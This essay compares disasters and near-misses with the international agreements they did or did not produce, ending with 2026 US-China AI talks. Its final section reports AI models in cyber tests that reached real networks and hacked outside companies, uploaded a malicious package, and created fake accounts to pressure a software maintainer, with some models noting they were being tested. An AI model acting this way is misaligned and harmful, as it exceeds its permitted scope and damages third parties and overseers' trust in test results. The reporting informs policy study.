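Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, called the result a success for Switzerland and for nuclear safety worldwide in the agency's announcement, *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. But Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quotes him as saying that, without support from the major nuclear countries, the goal "wasn't achieved". The statement quoted by Bloomberg is closer to what had happened to the legal proposal.

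There was also reason to doubt that reports and questions would be enough. At the convention's 2008 review meeting, other countries had urged Japan to check how well its reactors could withstand earthquakes and had criticised it over falsified inspection data, but they had no power to make it act.

Fukushima did not compress decision timelines or "weaken vetoes" on reactor safety, effects that Wilkinson and colleagues expect a crisis to have. It made the danger vivid, but it also showed owners of old reactors what the remedy would cost them.

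### COVID-19 and the missing annex

After COVID-19, governments did produce binding texts. In June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks, and the amendments entered into force in September 2025. On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the World Health Organization's member states, adopted the Pandemic Agreement. Eleven countries had abstained in the committee vote the day before. The agreement does not yet bind any country. Countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens, and it will then need 60 ratifications to enter into force.

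Some of the WHO Pandemic Agreement's weaknesses are in its main text, which gives WHO no authority to order lockdowns, travel restrictions or vaccination. Countries are to promote the transfer of manufacturing technology, but on mutually agreed terms, so a company can decline. The United States also left the negotiations in January 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from WHO.

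The annex contains the central bargain. A country where a dangerous new virus appears would quickly share samples and genetic sequences with the world's laboratories. In return, manufacturers that join the system would offer WHO a share of the vaccines, tests and drugs they make in a pandemic. The agreement sets a target of 20% of production, at least half of it free. Many poorer countries wanted a firm promise because they had waited months for COVID-19 vaccines while richer countries bought up the early supply. The agreement requires the two kinds of sharing to happen "on an equal footing" and leaves the annex to explain how.

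Negotiators have been trying to do that since July 2025. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares the two main proposals:

- The Africa Group wants the countries that supply samples and data to keep control of them. A user would gain access through national or regional centres, after accepting legally binding terms.
- The European Union would connect the laboratories and databases that already exist, with common rules but several ways of getting access.

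Both proposals include binding contracts with WHO, but they differ on who must sign one and when. In December 2025 more than 80 countries submitted draft contracts that would attach obligations from the moment of access. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that strict terms at the earliest stage would slow research, burden small companies and tempt people to bypass the system.

*WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), a briefing note from the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, questions the bargain of giving access to pathogens in exchange for benefits. Love argues that a country has little leverage in withholding a sample if companies can get the pathogen or its sequence elsewhere. He would impose benefit-sharing obligations when a manufacturer seeks approval to sell its product, since governments control that step. Pakistan, speaking for its region in November,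 answered that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it.

Love seems right about leverage, because once a virus has spread to a dozen countries, any of them can supply it. But his alternative depends on governments with large drug markets imposing conditions on their own manufacturers, and poorer countries are asking for contracts because they do not want to rely on those governments' goodwill.

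The World Health Assembly was supposed to consider the finished annex to the Pandemic Agreement in May 2026, but instead extended the talks by a year. In September negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", and some delegations saw no reason to hurry (Ramakrishnan 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). The French diplomat Anne-Claire Amprou, who had helped steer the main agreement to adoption, became co-chair for the ninth round in November (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). That round ended on 13 November without a text. Governments now aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

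The cause of the pandemic is also in dispute. A WHO-appointed expert group reported in June 2025 that the evidence favoured a natural spillover from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the data the group needed. Knowing the answer might have led governments to concentrate on animal markets or on laboratory safety, but it would not have made the stalled annex easier to agree on, because that dispute is about who gets vaccines.

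### Collisions at sea and a secret false alarm

Near-misses can also fail to produce agreements because there may be no victims and nothing for the public to see. The Cuban Missile Crisis still led to agreements because both leaders had lived through it and people around the world had followed it. Two later cases involving the United States and the Soviet Union went very differently.

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft routinely harassed one another. Ships cut across each other's paths, and pilots flew mock attacks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks in 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. That same month, a Soviet destroyer collided with the British aircraft carrier *Ark Royal*, and two Soviet sailors died.

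The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, and it took effect at once. Each navy promised to stay out of the other's formations, to use agreed signals when manoeuvring nearby, and not to simulate attacks on the other's ships or shine searchlights at their bridges. Officers from both sides would meet every year to review the latest complaints. The Soviets had also wanted fixed minimum distances between ships, but the Americans refused. Some harassment continued, and Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, but both navies kept using the agreement.

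These incidents had several advantages as triggers. Crews on both sides saw, photographed and reported them, and they happened too often for either navy to dismiss them as freak events. The remedy was also easy to accept, because nobody had to give up a ship or admit fault for an earlier collision. Politics mattered too, since the American proposal was already four years old when the agreement was signed, at a summit where the leaders also agreed to limit nuclear weapons.

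On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely detected the launch of one American missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket engines. Other officers might well have stopped a retaliatory strike even if Petrov had passed on the warning as real. The false alarm was still a serious failure, and it came three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

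The Soviet government kept the false alarm secret, so nobody outside the Soviet Union could propose a remedy. The public learned of the alarm only in the 1990s. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects and this could create a risk of nuclear war. It is debatable whether an alarm that ended within minutes met that description, and only the Soviet government knew enough to raise the question.

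A near-miss can become public and still produce no agreement, so secrecy is probably not the whole explanation. In November 1979, an American warning computer showed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training scenario into it. The press soon reported the false alarm, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter. The United States moved such tests to a separate facility, but no treaty on false alarms followed. As with Three Mile Island, the country responsible could treat a dangerous fault as its own to repair.

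### Did Able Archer frighten anyone?

In November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for launching nuclear weapons. Some historians think it brought the world close to war, while others think hardly anyone in Moscow was alarmed.

Intelligence reports are the main evidence that the danger was real. Soviet spies had been under orders since 1981 to look for signs of a surprise attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, reported that his superiors had sent urgent messages during the exercise. American intelligence also had reports that Soviet air forces were taking unusual steps, including loading nuclear weapons onto aircraft in East Germany. A secret 1990 review for the US president, released in 2015, concluded that the United States might have put relations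 with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" without realising it. Nate Jones, a researcher who campaigned for the release of the documents, largely agrees.

Simon Miles, in a 2020 article based partly on archives of the Soviet Union's allies, argues that Soviet commanders watched Able Archer 83 closely and understood that it was an exercise. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 also judged that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. The dispute over how alarmed the Soviets were is partly about different people, since a commander may load aircraft as a precaution while the political leadership stays fairly calm. The most important Soviet records from those days are still closed, and the available evidence for a local alert is stronger than the evidence that the leadership was about to launch missiles.

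Reagan's reaction is just as uncertain. On 18 November, a week after Able Archer ended, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone should reassure them. In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech. The political scientist Beth Fischer argues that Able Archer helped cause this change. But the diary entry does not mention the exercise, and he received detailed British intelligence about Soviet fears only later. He had also met privately with the Soviet ambassador in February 1983, and in October he had watched a television film about nuclear war that left him, he wrote, "greatly depressed". Able Archer may have reinforced a change already under way.

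Whatever effect Able Archer had on Reagan, it produced no agreement of its own. In 1986 European and North American states agreed in Stockholm to give advance notice of large military exercises, but governments had settled the mandate for those talks in September 1983, before Able Archer took place. The Stockholm rules also applied only to exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks in the field, so they would not have covered Able Archer, which was a rehearsal by headquarters staff.

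### When a lucky escape feels like success

Even when people know about a near-miss, they may draw the wrong lesson from it. In the first experiment in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and people who worked for NASA rated a manager who had made questionable decisions on a space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and escaped failure only by chance in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and clearly above the one whose mission had failed.

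A second set of experiments tested whether near-misses change what people do next. Participants had to decide whether to take a risk in a simulated Mars rover mission. All of them saw the same data on failures, but an online supplement by Dillon and Tinsley shows that only one group also read a final paragraph about earlier near-misses. The people who read it were more willing to take the risk. It felt less dangerous to them, though they did not necessarily think failure had become less likely.

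A run of good outcomes is some evidence of safety and can justify a little more confidence, but that evidence can be weak. If a storm had a hypothetical 40% chance of wrecking each ship, three ships in a row would still come through about 22% of the time.

Near-misses can also make people less cautious. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a paper in which Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took more risks when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur (a "resilient" near-miss) and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened (a "vulnerable" near-miss). They found this pattern with hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. According to the risk communication specialist Peter Sandman, people find near-misses reassuring much more often than alarming.

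Personality matters as well. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a 10-item questionnaire, cut down from 21 items after testing on 298 people recruited online. People's answers helped predict how they would respond to a fictional near-disaster.

These experiments tested individuals making hypothetical choices, so the results may not apply to governments. According to a summary on PreventionWeb, the logical next step is to study group decisions, including which view would prevail if some members had experienced a resilient near-miss and others a vulnerable one. International negotiations raise the same problem on a larger scale. Governments can interpret Petrov's false alarm as evidence that a warning system is dangerously unreliable or that human judgement works as a safeguard. A government that does not want to change its forces has a reason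 to prefer the second interpretation.

### Where each case broke down

The cases failed at different stages.

| Event | How far a binding proposal got | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Experts agreed on its substance, then recommended guidelines | Governments saw the harm as domestic |
| Fukushima, 2011 | A formal amendment reached a diplomatic conference | Opposition from countries with costly old reactors or exports to protect |
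| COVID-19 | Adopted in 2025, but not open for signature | Disagreement over who must share what, and when |
| Soviet false alarm, September 1983 | Nobody outside could propose one | Secrecy |
| Able Archer, November 1983 | None | Secrecy, and doubt about whether there had been a near-miss at all |

Disputes about causes hindered agreement most in the case of Able Archer, where even the existence of the danger is uncertain. For COVID-19, such a dispute made prevention harder to discuss but was a smaller obstacle than the distribution of vaccines. Fukushima is the most discouraging of the five cases for anyone who hopes that a big enough disaster will produce agreement. The countries that would have had to pay for Switzerland's proposal rejected it, even though the accident was public, its physical cause was well understood, an international agency was ready to act, and the proposal included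 a specific text.

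## What separates the shocks that led to agreements from those that did not?

Two recent lists suggest what a shock needs before it can lead to an agreement. Both were compiled to help judge whether an AI disaster would lead to international rules, but they are based on older disasters.

### Two lists of conditions

Ben Norman, who writes about AI governance, compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the thinning of the ozone layer and COVID-19. Norman chose well-documented cases that often come up in debates about AI and that differed in how much cooperation followed. Five conditions seemed to make an agreement more likely:

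- **Existing institutions:** a body with technical expertise and enough standing to bring governments together and draft a treaty quickly.
- **Clear attribution:** no serious doubt about what caused the harm.
- **Harm across borders:** direct damage to several countries.
- **Aligned politics:** incentives strong enough to outweigh rivalry between states.
- **Available solutions:** technical or policy measures that governments can adopt at once.

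Norman warns that the conditions overlap, and offers them as a rough guide rather than a way of predicting outcomes.

In a March 2026 paper for Chatham House, Wilkinson and colleagues used desk research and expert interviews to study the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19. They chose these cases because the scale of the harm and the style of the response varied so much. They argue that the response to the financial crisis succeeded because it met four conditions at once. The harm was symmetric, meaning it hit all the major economies; capable institutions already existed; people broadly agreed on what was happening, which the paper calls "epistemic clarity"; and authority was concentrated, so a few officials could act without waiting for everyone who might normally block them. They argue that COVID-19 did not meet these conditions.

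WannaCry was malicious software that locked the files on a computer and demanded a ransom. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Afterwards, Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks, but governments made no new agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction. They credit the attack with helping to clarify that hospitals and other critical infrastructure are off limits. However, the UN norms they cite date from as early as 2015, two years before WannaCry, so the attack can at most have encouraged governments to reaffirm them.

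Both lists include existing institutions and a clear cause, but Norman requires only that the harm cross borders, while Chatham House requires that it affect all major powers equally. Neither version fits the older cases very well. Chernobyl's fallout landed mainly on Europe, yet the United States signed both conventions on the first day. COVID-19 killed people in every major power, yet the agreement took five years. The Cuban Missile Crisis ended without war, so if "harm" means damage already done, both lists would have ruled out the hotline.

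None of the three Chatham House cases quickly led to a treaty, either. The list therefore covers successful crisis management and regulation in a broad sense, and may not apply to treaties.

Mucciaroni found Kingdon's model hard to falsify, and "aligned politics" has the same problem. One way around this is to estimate, before anyone votes, what a text would cost each government. French and American spending on reactor upgrades after Fukushima is an example of such a cost.

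### The financial crisis of 2008

The financial crisis began when the American market in risky home loans collapsed, and it spread through banks that depended on one another for credit. It destroyed more than $2 trillion in asset values, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Two months later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, met in Washington and adopted a plan with 47 actions.

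The G20 met again in London on 2 April 2009 and agreed in its *London Summit* (2009) statement to establish a Financial Stability Board "with a strengthened mandate". The board would work with the International Monetary Fund to give early warning of financial risks. It replaced the Financial Stability Forum, a smaller body that rich countries had set up in 1999, and took in every G20 country, the Forum's existing members, Spain and the European Commission. The G20 did not have to design an organisation from nothing, and the Financial Stability Board (2009) accurately described the change as re-establishing the Forum on "stronger institutional ground".

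The other main result was Basel III, a set of standards that central banks and regulators agreed in 2010. It requires banks to fund more of their lending with their owners' money, known as capital, so that they can absorb larger losses. Regulators also score each bank on its importance to the world's financial system, and banks that score above a threshold automatically face closer supervision and must hold even more capital.

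Neither result is a treaty. The board cannot legally bind its members, and Basel III takes effect only when each country writes it into its own rules. Most major financial centres have done so, including China, the European Union and the United States. This arrangement let regulators agree on standards without ratification by dozens of parliaments and revise them later among themselves, but it also let governments weaken the standards at home.

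The causes were not as clear as Wilkinson and colleagues say. Officials understood how losses at one bank endangered another, but they disagreed about what had made the system so fragile. The official American inquiry split over that question in 2011, after regulators had already settled Basel III. Governments apparently needed a shared understanding of how losses spread, but they could reach an agreement without settling who was to blame.

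Poorer countries had little influence over the new rules, even though the crisis damaged their economies. Their limited influence probably made agreement easier, which suggests a trade-off between speed and inclusiveness.

### The cases side by side

The table shows the number of days from each shock to signature or adoption. The starting dates are 15 April 1912 for the *Titanic*, 28 October 1962 for Cuba (the day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles), 26 April 1986 for Chernobyl, 15 September 2008 for the financial crisis, 11 March 2011 for Fukushima, and 30 January 2020 for COVID-19, when WHO declared an international emergency.

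| Shock and result | Days | Draft before the shock? | Forum before the shock? | Cost of the text to its parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl: two conventions | 153 | Yes, as voluntary guidelines | Yes, the IAEA | Low: contact points and reports |
| Financial crisis: Financial Stability Board | 199 | No, but there was a body to enlarge | Yes | Low for the board, high for Basel III |
| Cuba: hotline | 235 | In outline, in both sides' disarmament plans | Yes, in Geneva | Very low: cables and teleprinters |
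| Cuba: test ban | 281 | Yes, in full | Yes, in Geneva | Moderate: no tests in the open air |
| *Titanic*: convention on safety at sea | 645 | Scattered proposals, no treaty text | No permanent one | Moderate: boats, radio operators, stronger new ships |
| COVID-19: Pandemic Agreement | 1,937 | No | Yes, WHO | High for countries that make vaccines |
| Fukushima: political declaration only | 1,431 | No; Switzerland wrote one in 2013 | Yes, the IAEA | High for owners of old reactors, if the amendment had passed |
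| Three Mile Island: guidelines only | – | No | Yes, the IAEA | Low, apart from fears about liability |
| WannaCry: no new agreement | – | Voluntary norms of 2015 | Only UN expert talks | No text to cost |

Some of the starting dates are debatable. Counting from August 2007, when credit markets first seized up, would put the Financial Stability Board at about 600 days instead of 199. Counting the Cuban cases from the discovery of the missiles would add less than two weeks. The treaties stay in the same order if the count ends at entry into force, which took 184 days for the Chernobyl notification convention, 235 for the hotline and 347 for the test ban. The 1914 convention never took full effect, and the Pandemic Agreement has not yet done so.

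Whether a forum already existed does not explain which shocks led to agreements. The IAEA was available after Three Mile Island and Fukushima as well as after Chernobyl, and the slowest agreement in the table came from an organisation with its own treaty-making powers. Lacking a forum may still cause delays. After the *Titanic* sank, Britain had to arrange a conference, which took much longer than the conference itself.

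Agreements that started from existing text were finished sooner. The three that started from a draft, or at least from proposals in both sides' official texts, were all finished within ten months. The other two took 21 months and more than five years.

Cost fits the outcomes about as well as drafts do, and it helps explain cases that drafts cannot. Switzerland's amendment was short and clear, but it failed because some governments expected it to be expensive. Basel III is the exception, since regulators agreed on it within about two years even though it was expensive for banks. It had a long transition period, and it raised costs for competing banks in many countries together, so no country had to fear that only its own banks would suffer.

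The cost column, though, partly reflects what negotiators did to get an agreement, not only how demanding the subject was before the shock. Negotiators in a hurry remove the most burdensome terms. They left underground tests out of the test ban and compensation out of the Chernobyl conventions, which made both agreements less demanding.

### How much can nine rows prove?

These cases provide very little evidence that having a draft or an outline speeds up agreement. Five cases remain after excluding the Financial Stability Board, which is not an agreement of the same kind. The three that had a draft or an outline were the fastest, but if drafts made no difference and the order were random, this would still happen one time in ten. The hotline and the test ban also came from the same crisis, so it is fairer to count them as one case. That leaves two cases with drafts and two without, and chance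 alone would produce the pattern one time in six.

That calculation is generous, because it treats famous cases as a random sample.

Other explanations fit the same five agreements. All three of the fast ones concerned nuclear dangers, and neither of the slow ones did, so governments may move faster when the subject is nuclear. Three Mile Island and Fukushima count against that idea, but those accidents may have frightened foreign governments less, and with so few cases one can nearly always find a way to explain counterexamples.

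This problem gets worse as the list of conditions grows. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and Norman's four cases can cover at most four of them. Norman therefore cannot tell whether all five conditions are necessary, or whether two of them are enough and the other three tend to occur alongside them. The same problem affects the four conditions in the Chatham House paper. Of its three cases, only the financial crisis met all four, and the two less successful cases differ from it in several ways at once.

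The lists are still useful as questions to ask about a new shock. They give no basis for putting a probability on a treaty.

### Antarctica and outer space

Agreements that governments made in quieter times help to show whether a shock is needed at all.

No disaster preceded the Antarctic Treaty, though there had been some friction, including in 1952, when Argentines fired over the heads of a British party. By the late 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. Twelve countries had worked there during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme. In May 1958 the United States invited the other eleven to negotiate, and all twelve signed the treaty on 1 December 1959. It bans military activity, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste, and sets the territorial claims aside without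 settling them.

The Antarctic Treaty lets its main parties inspect each other's stations at any time. The Soviet Union accepted this in 1959, while its diplomats in Geneva were arguing with the West about inspections for a test ban. The governments, the year and the general level of mistrust were the same in both negotiations. The obvious difference is that inspectors in Antarctica would see weather instruments, while inspectors in the Soviet Union might see military secrets. This comparison is some of the better evidence that what a text requires governments to give up affects whether they accept it.

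The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit or claim the Moon, was also reached largely without a shock. Much of its content came from two resolutions that the UN General Assembly had passed in 1963, so a rough text already existed. Neither superpower had stationed such weapons in orbit or urgently wanted to. The example is slightly less clear because an American nuclear test in space had damaged several satellites in 1962, but that was more than four years earlier, and the 1963 test ban had already prohibited such explosions.

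The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature on 27 January 1967. That same evening, three American astronauts died in a fire in their Apollo spacecraft during a launch-pad rehearsal. The treaty requires states to help astronauts in distress. If the fire had happened a few months earlier, people would very likely now describe that requirement as a response to it.

These two treaties establish that a disaster is not necessary, though two famous examples cannot show how often governments reach agreements in quiet periods.

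### Did the ozone hole lead to the Montreal Protocol?

The ozone agreements are harder to classify. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were rising and destroying this ozone. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production and use of CFCs. Scientists had discovered the Antarctic "ozone hole" between those dates, and many people assume that the discovery led to the treaty.

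Negotiations to protect the ozone layer began before the discovery of the ozone hole. In May 1984 the governing council of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) asked a group of legal and technical experts to finish a general convention on the ozone layer and to "continue to elaborate a possible draft protocol" on controlling CFCs, according to UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985). The convention was in its fifth revised draft when governments met in Vienna, and they adopted it on 22 March 1985, according to UNEP's *Vienna Convention Final Act* (1985). It provided for research and the exchange of information but set no limits on CFCs. The United States and several allies had wanted to restrict CFCs in spray cans, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, so the conference resolved to keep negotiating a protocol.

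Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* on 16 May 1985 (BAS Club, *marking 40 years since the discovery of the ozone hole*, 2025), 55 days after governments signed the Vienna Convention. Spring ozone over their station had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. They argued that existing computer models, which predicted only small changes for at least a decade, were inadequate. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, 853 days after the paper appeared.

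EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* says that quick action was possible because the Vienna meeting had given UNEP the power to start negotiating a protocol. That is nearly right, but the experts had already been working on one. Comparing the treaty with earlier texts indicates that the idea of a CFC protocol did not come from the discovery of the ozone hole.

Accounts differ on how much the ozone hole affected the protocol's contents. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005) that most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly during the talks, because it did not match their models and might have had natural causes. He called the treaty preventive action rather than a response to any event. *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019) also considers the effect of the discovery negligible and puts more weight on American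 business interests. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, so its companies had already paid for part of the change while their European competitors had not. In 1986 an alliance of some 500 American producers and users announced its support for international limits.

Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, agrees about American industry but thinks the ozone hole mattered. People had pictured the ozone layer as a fabric slowly wearing thin. A "hole" was much more alarming, and because it was unexpected, it made policymakers focus on the problem.

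These accounts can be reconciled, because a scientist may set aside a measurement that no model can explain, while a minister who sees it on the news starts to worry. Benedick's account carries weight because he took part in the negotiations, but he also had some reason to present his treaty as an act of foresight. The timing does not show whether the ozone hole led to the agreement, because the hole was reported and American companies changed their minds in the same period, between Vienna and Montreal. If the hole did contribute, it probably did not do so through public pressure. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* cites an American poll from the winter after Montreal in which ozone ranked fourteenth out of 28 environmental problems.

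 The discovery probably added urgency to a negotiation that was already moving, and may have made deep cuts easier to accept.

The Antarctic ozone hole had a clearer effect on the Montreal Protocol after the signing than before it. An expedition was taking measurements over Antarctica as negotiators finished in Montreal, and in March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Benedick says the report put the role of CFCs beyond dispute, although Grundmann maintains that the panel agreed on the decline but not on its causes. Governments then strengthened the protocol repeatedly, extending it from 8 chemicals to more than 90. This was fairly easy because they had built regular scientific reviews into the treaty.

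The ozone agreement is also the best counterexample to the idea that, without a disaster, only inexpensive agreements succeed. Benedick recalls that governments expected substantial short-term costs, with billions of dollars of investment at stake. Grundmann describes the disruption as minimal, since low-cost substitutes were becoming available and five companies in four countries dominated production. Both can be right, because the costs turned out lower than feared. Dialogue Earth notes that DuPont, the largest producer, had patented a process in 1980 for making the leading substitute. Negotiators in 1987 still had to act on what they expected. They accepted a text that looked expensive while the science was unsettled, without the clear cause that appears on both lists of conditions.

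### Does a ready text make agreement faster?

In the table, agreements came faster when a draft already existed, but officials may tend to write drafts on subjects where their governments already nearly agree. The near-agreement would then explain both the draft and the speed. The Chernobyl guidelines, which Soviet and Western experts had written together, are consistent with this explanation.

Dividing the count into two stages helps a little. The table below separates the time the necessary governments took to accept the idea, at least in principle, from the time they then took to finish.

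| Agreement | Days from shock to acceptance in principle | Days from acceptance to signature or adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban | 247 (Khrushchev's speech in East Berlin) | 34 |
| Hotline | 159 (Soviet acceptance in Geneva) | 76 |
| Chernobyl conventions | 25 (decision of the IAEA's board) | 128 |
| Pandemic Agreement | 671 (decision to negotiate, December 2021) | 1,266 |

The test ban shows that governments can have a draft treaty and still be far from agreement. The Soviet Union rejected the Western text in August 1962, and having that text did not shorten the eight months it took Khrushchev to accept a partial ban after the Cuban missile crisis. Once he accepted, the governments finished the treaty in five weeks, which they probably could not have done without a draft to work through article by article.

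The Incidents at Sea Agreement gives a rough idea of how long an agreement takes when there is no agreed text to start from. The Soviet Union accepted talks in November 1970, and the Soviet and US governments signed eighteen months later. But the talks did not begin until October 1971, so much of the delay had nothing to do with drafting.

The sinking of the *Titanic* allows a closer comparison, because the same shock led to two agreements. Governments revised the radio rules within 81 days but took 645 days to agree on rules for ships. Lifeboats were hardly more controversial than radio by then, so near-agreement was not enough to produce a quick treaty. Governments already had a radio convention to amend, but they also had a radio conference scheduled, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference was due to the existing convention.

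After COVID-19, by contrast, governments took about 1,580 days to amend the International Health Regulations, even though the text and a forum for negotiating it already existed. That was only a year less than they needed for an entirely new agreement. Where states disagree about substance, an existing text evidently saves them little time.

Having a draft text ready probably speeds up the last stage by something like months once the governments that matter are willing to agree, but there is no sign in these cases that it makes them willing.

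## What have AI incidents led governments to agree so far?

Between July and November 2026, several AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that AI models had entered or attacked real computer systems during tests. In the same months, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel. The two governments had already agreed in May, before these disclosures, to talk about AI safety, so this may not be a simple case of a shock leading to an agreement. They have published only a few sentences about the channel.

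### Tests that reached real systems

AI companies test how well their models can break into computers, since a model with this skill could help criminals as well as defenders. These tests should run in an isolated, simulated network. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes four cases in which this isolation failed. Anthropic had disclosed the cases between 30 July and 9 September. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake gave the models internet access, and they broke into outsiders' systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

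Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, but it did not excuse them as honest confusion. It judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning not what the developers wanted, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June one of its models had entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

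The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, had its own incident in July, which it described in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The testers had given Mythos 5 internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute later replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often answered, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test, which makes their lower attack rate harder to interpret.

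The reported harm was small. The institute stated that its incident caused no harm, and OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached the records of individual patients. Even when an intruder takes nothing, the system's owner loses time and money.

These events count as near-misses because the outcome depended heavily on which system the model reached. A statistics service is a fairly harmless place for a model to end up, but a hospital network would have been more dangerous. The events are weaker near-misses than the Cuban Missile Crisis, since nobody has shown that any of them came close to a catastrophe. But several happened at different organisations within a few months, so they are hard to dismiss as freak events, like the collisions between American and Soviet warships.

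### Talks planned before the disclosures

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. It was a political statement with no means of verification, and it required little of either government, because neither was publicly proposing to let a machine make the decision. The statement preceded the first of the 2026 disclosures by about twenty months.

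President Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). On 21 July, nine days before Anthropic's first disclosure, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) cited a Reuters report that officials expected to meet before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. They would discuss the risks of increasingly powerful models and the tensions that the AI race had caused.

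According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators attributed American interest in the subject to Washington's fear of losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. That explanation flatters China, but it was circulating before Anthropic disclosed anything, and neither side needed the incidents as a reason to meet.

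On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The officials were there for a round of trade negotiations that also covered tariffs. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the proposal left out American controls on exports of advanced chips, and that China had not yet said whether it accepted. China's commerce ministry afterwards called the discussion the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

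Trump did not sound alarmed by the summer's incidents. On 24 September, the main day of the summit, he said that AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was also China's position. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes the remark from Bloomberg. Two days later, both governments announced the dialogue and the channel.

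### Two accounts of one agreement

The White House published the American text in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council, its cabinet, published a parallel account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages side by side. They are nearly identical, and each is three sentences long. The governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, hold another exchange around November, and establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

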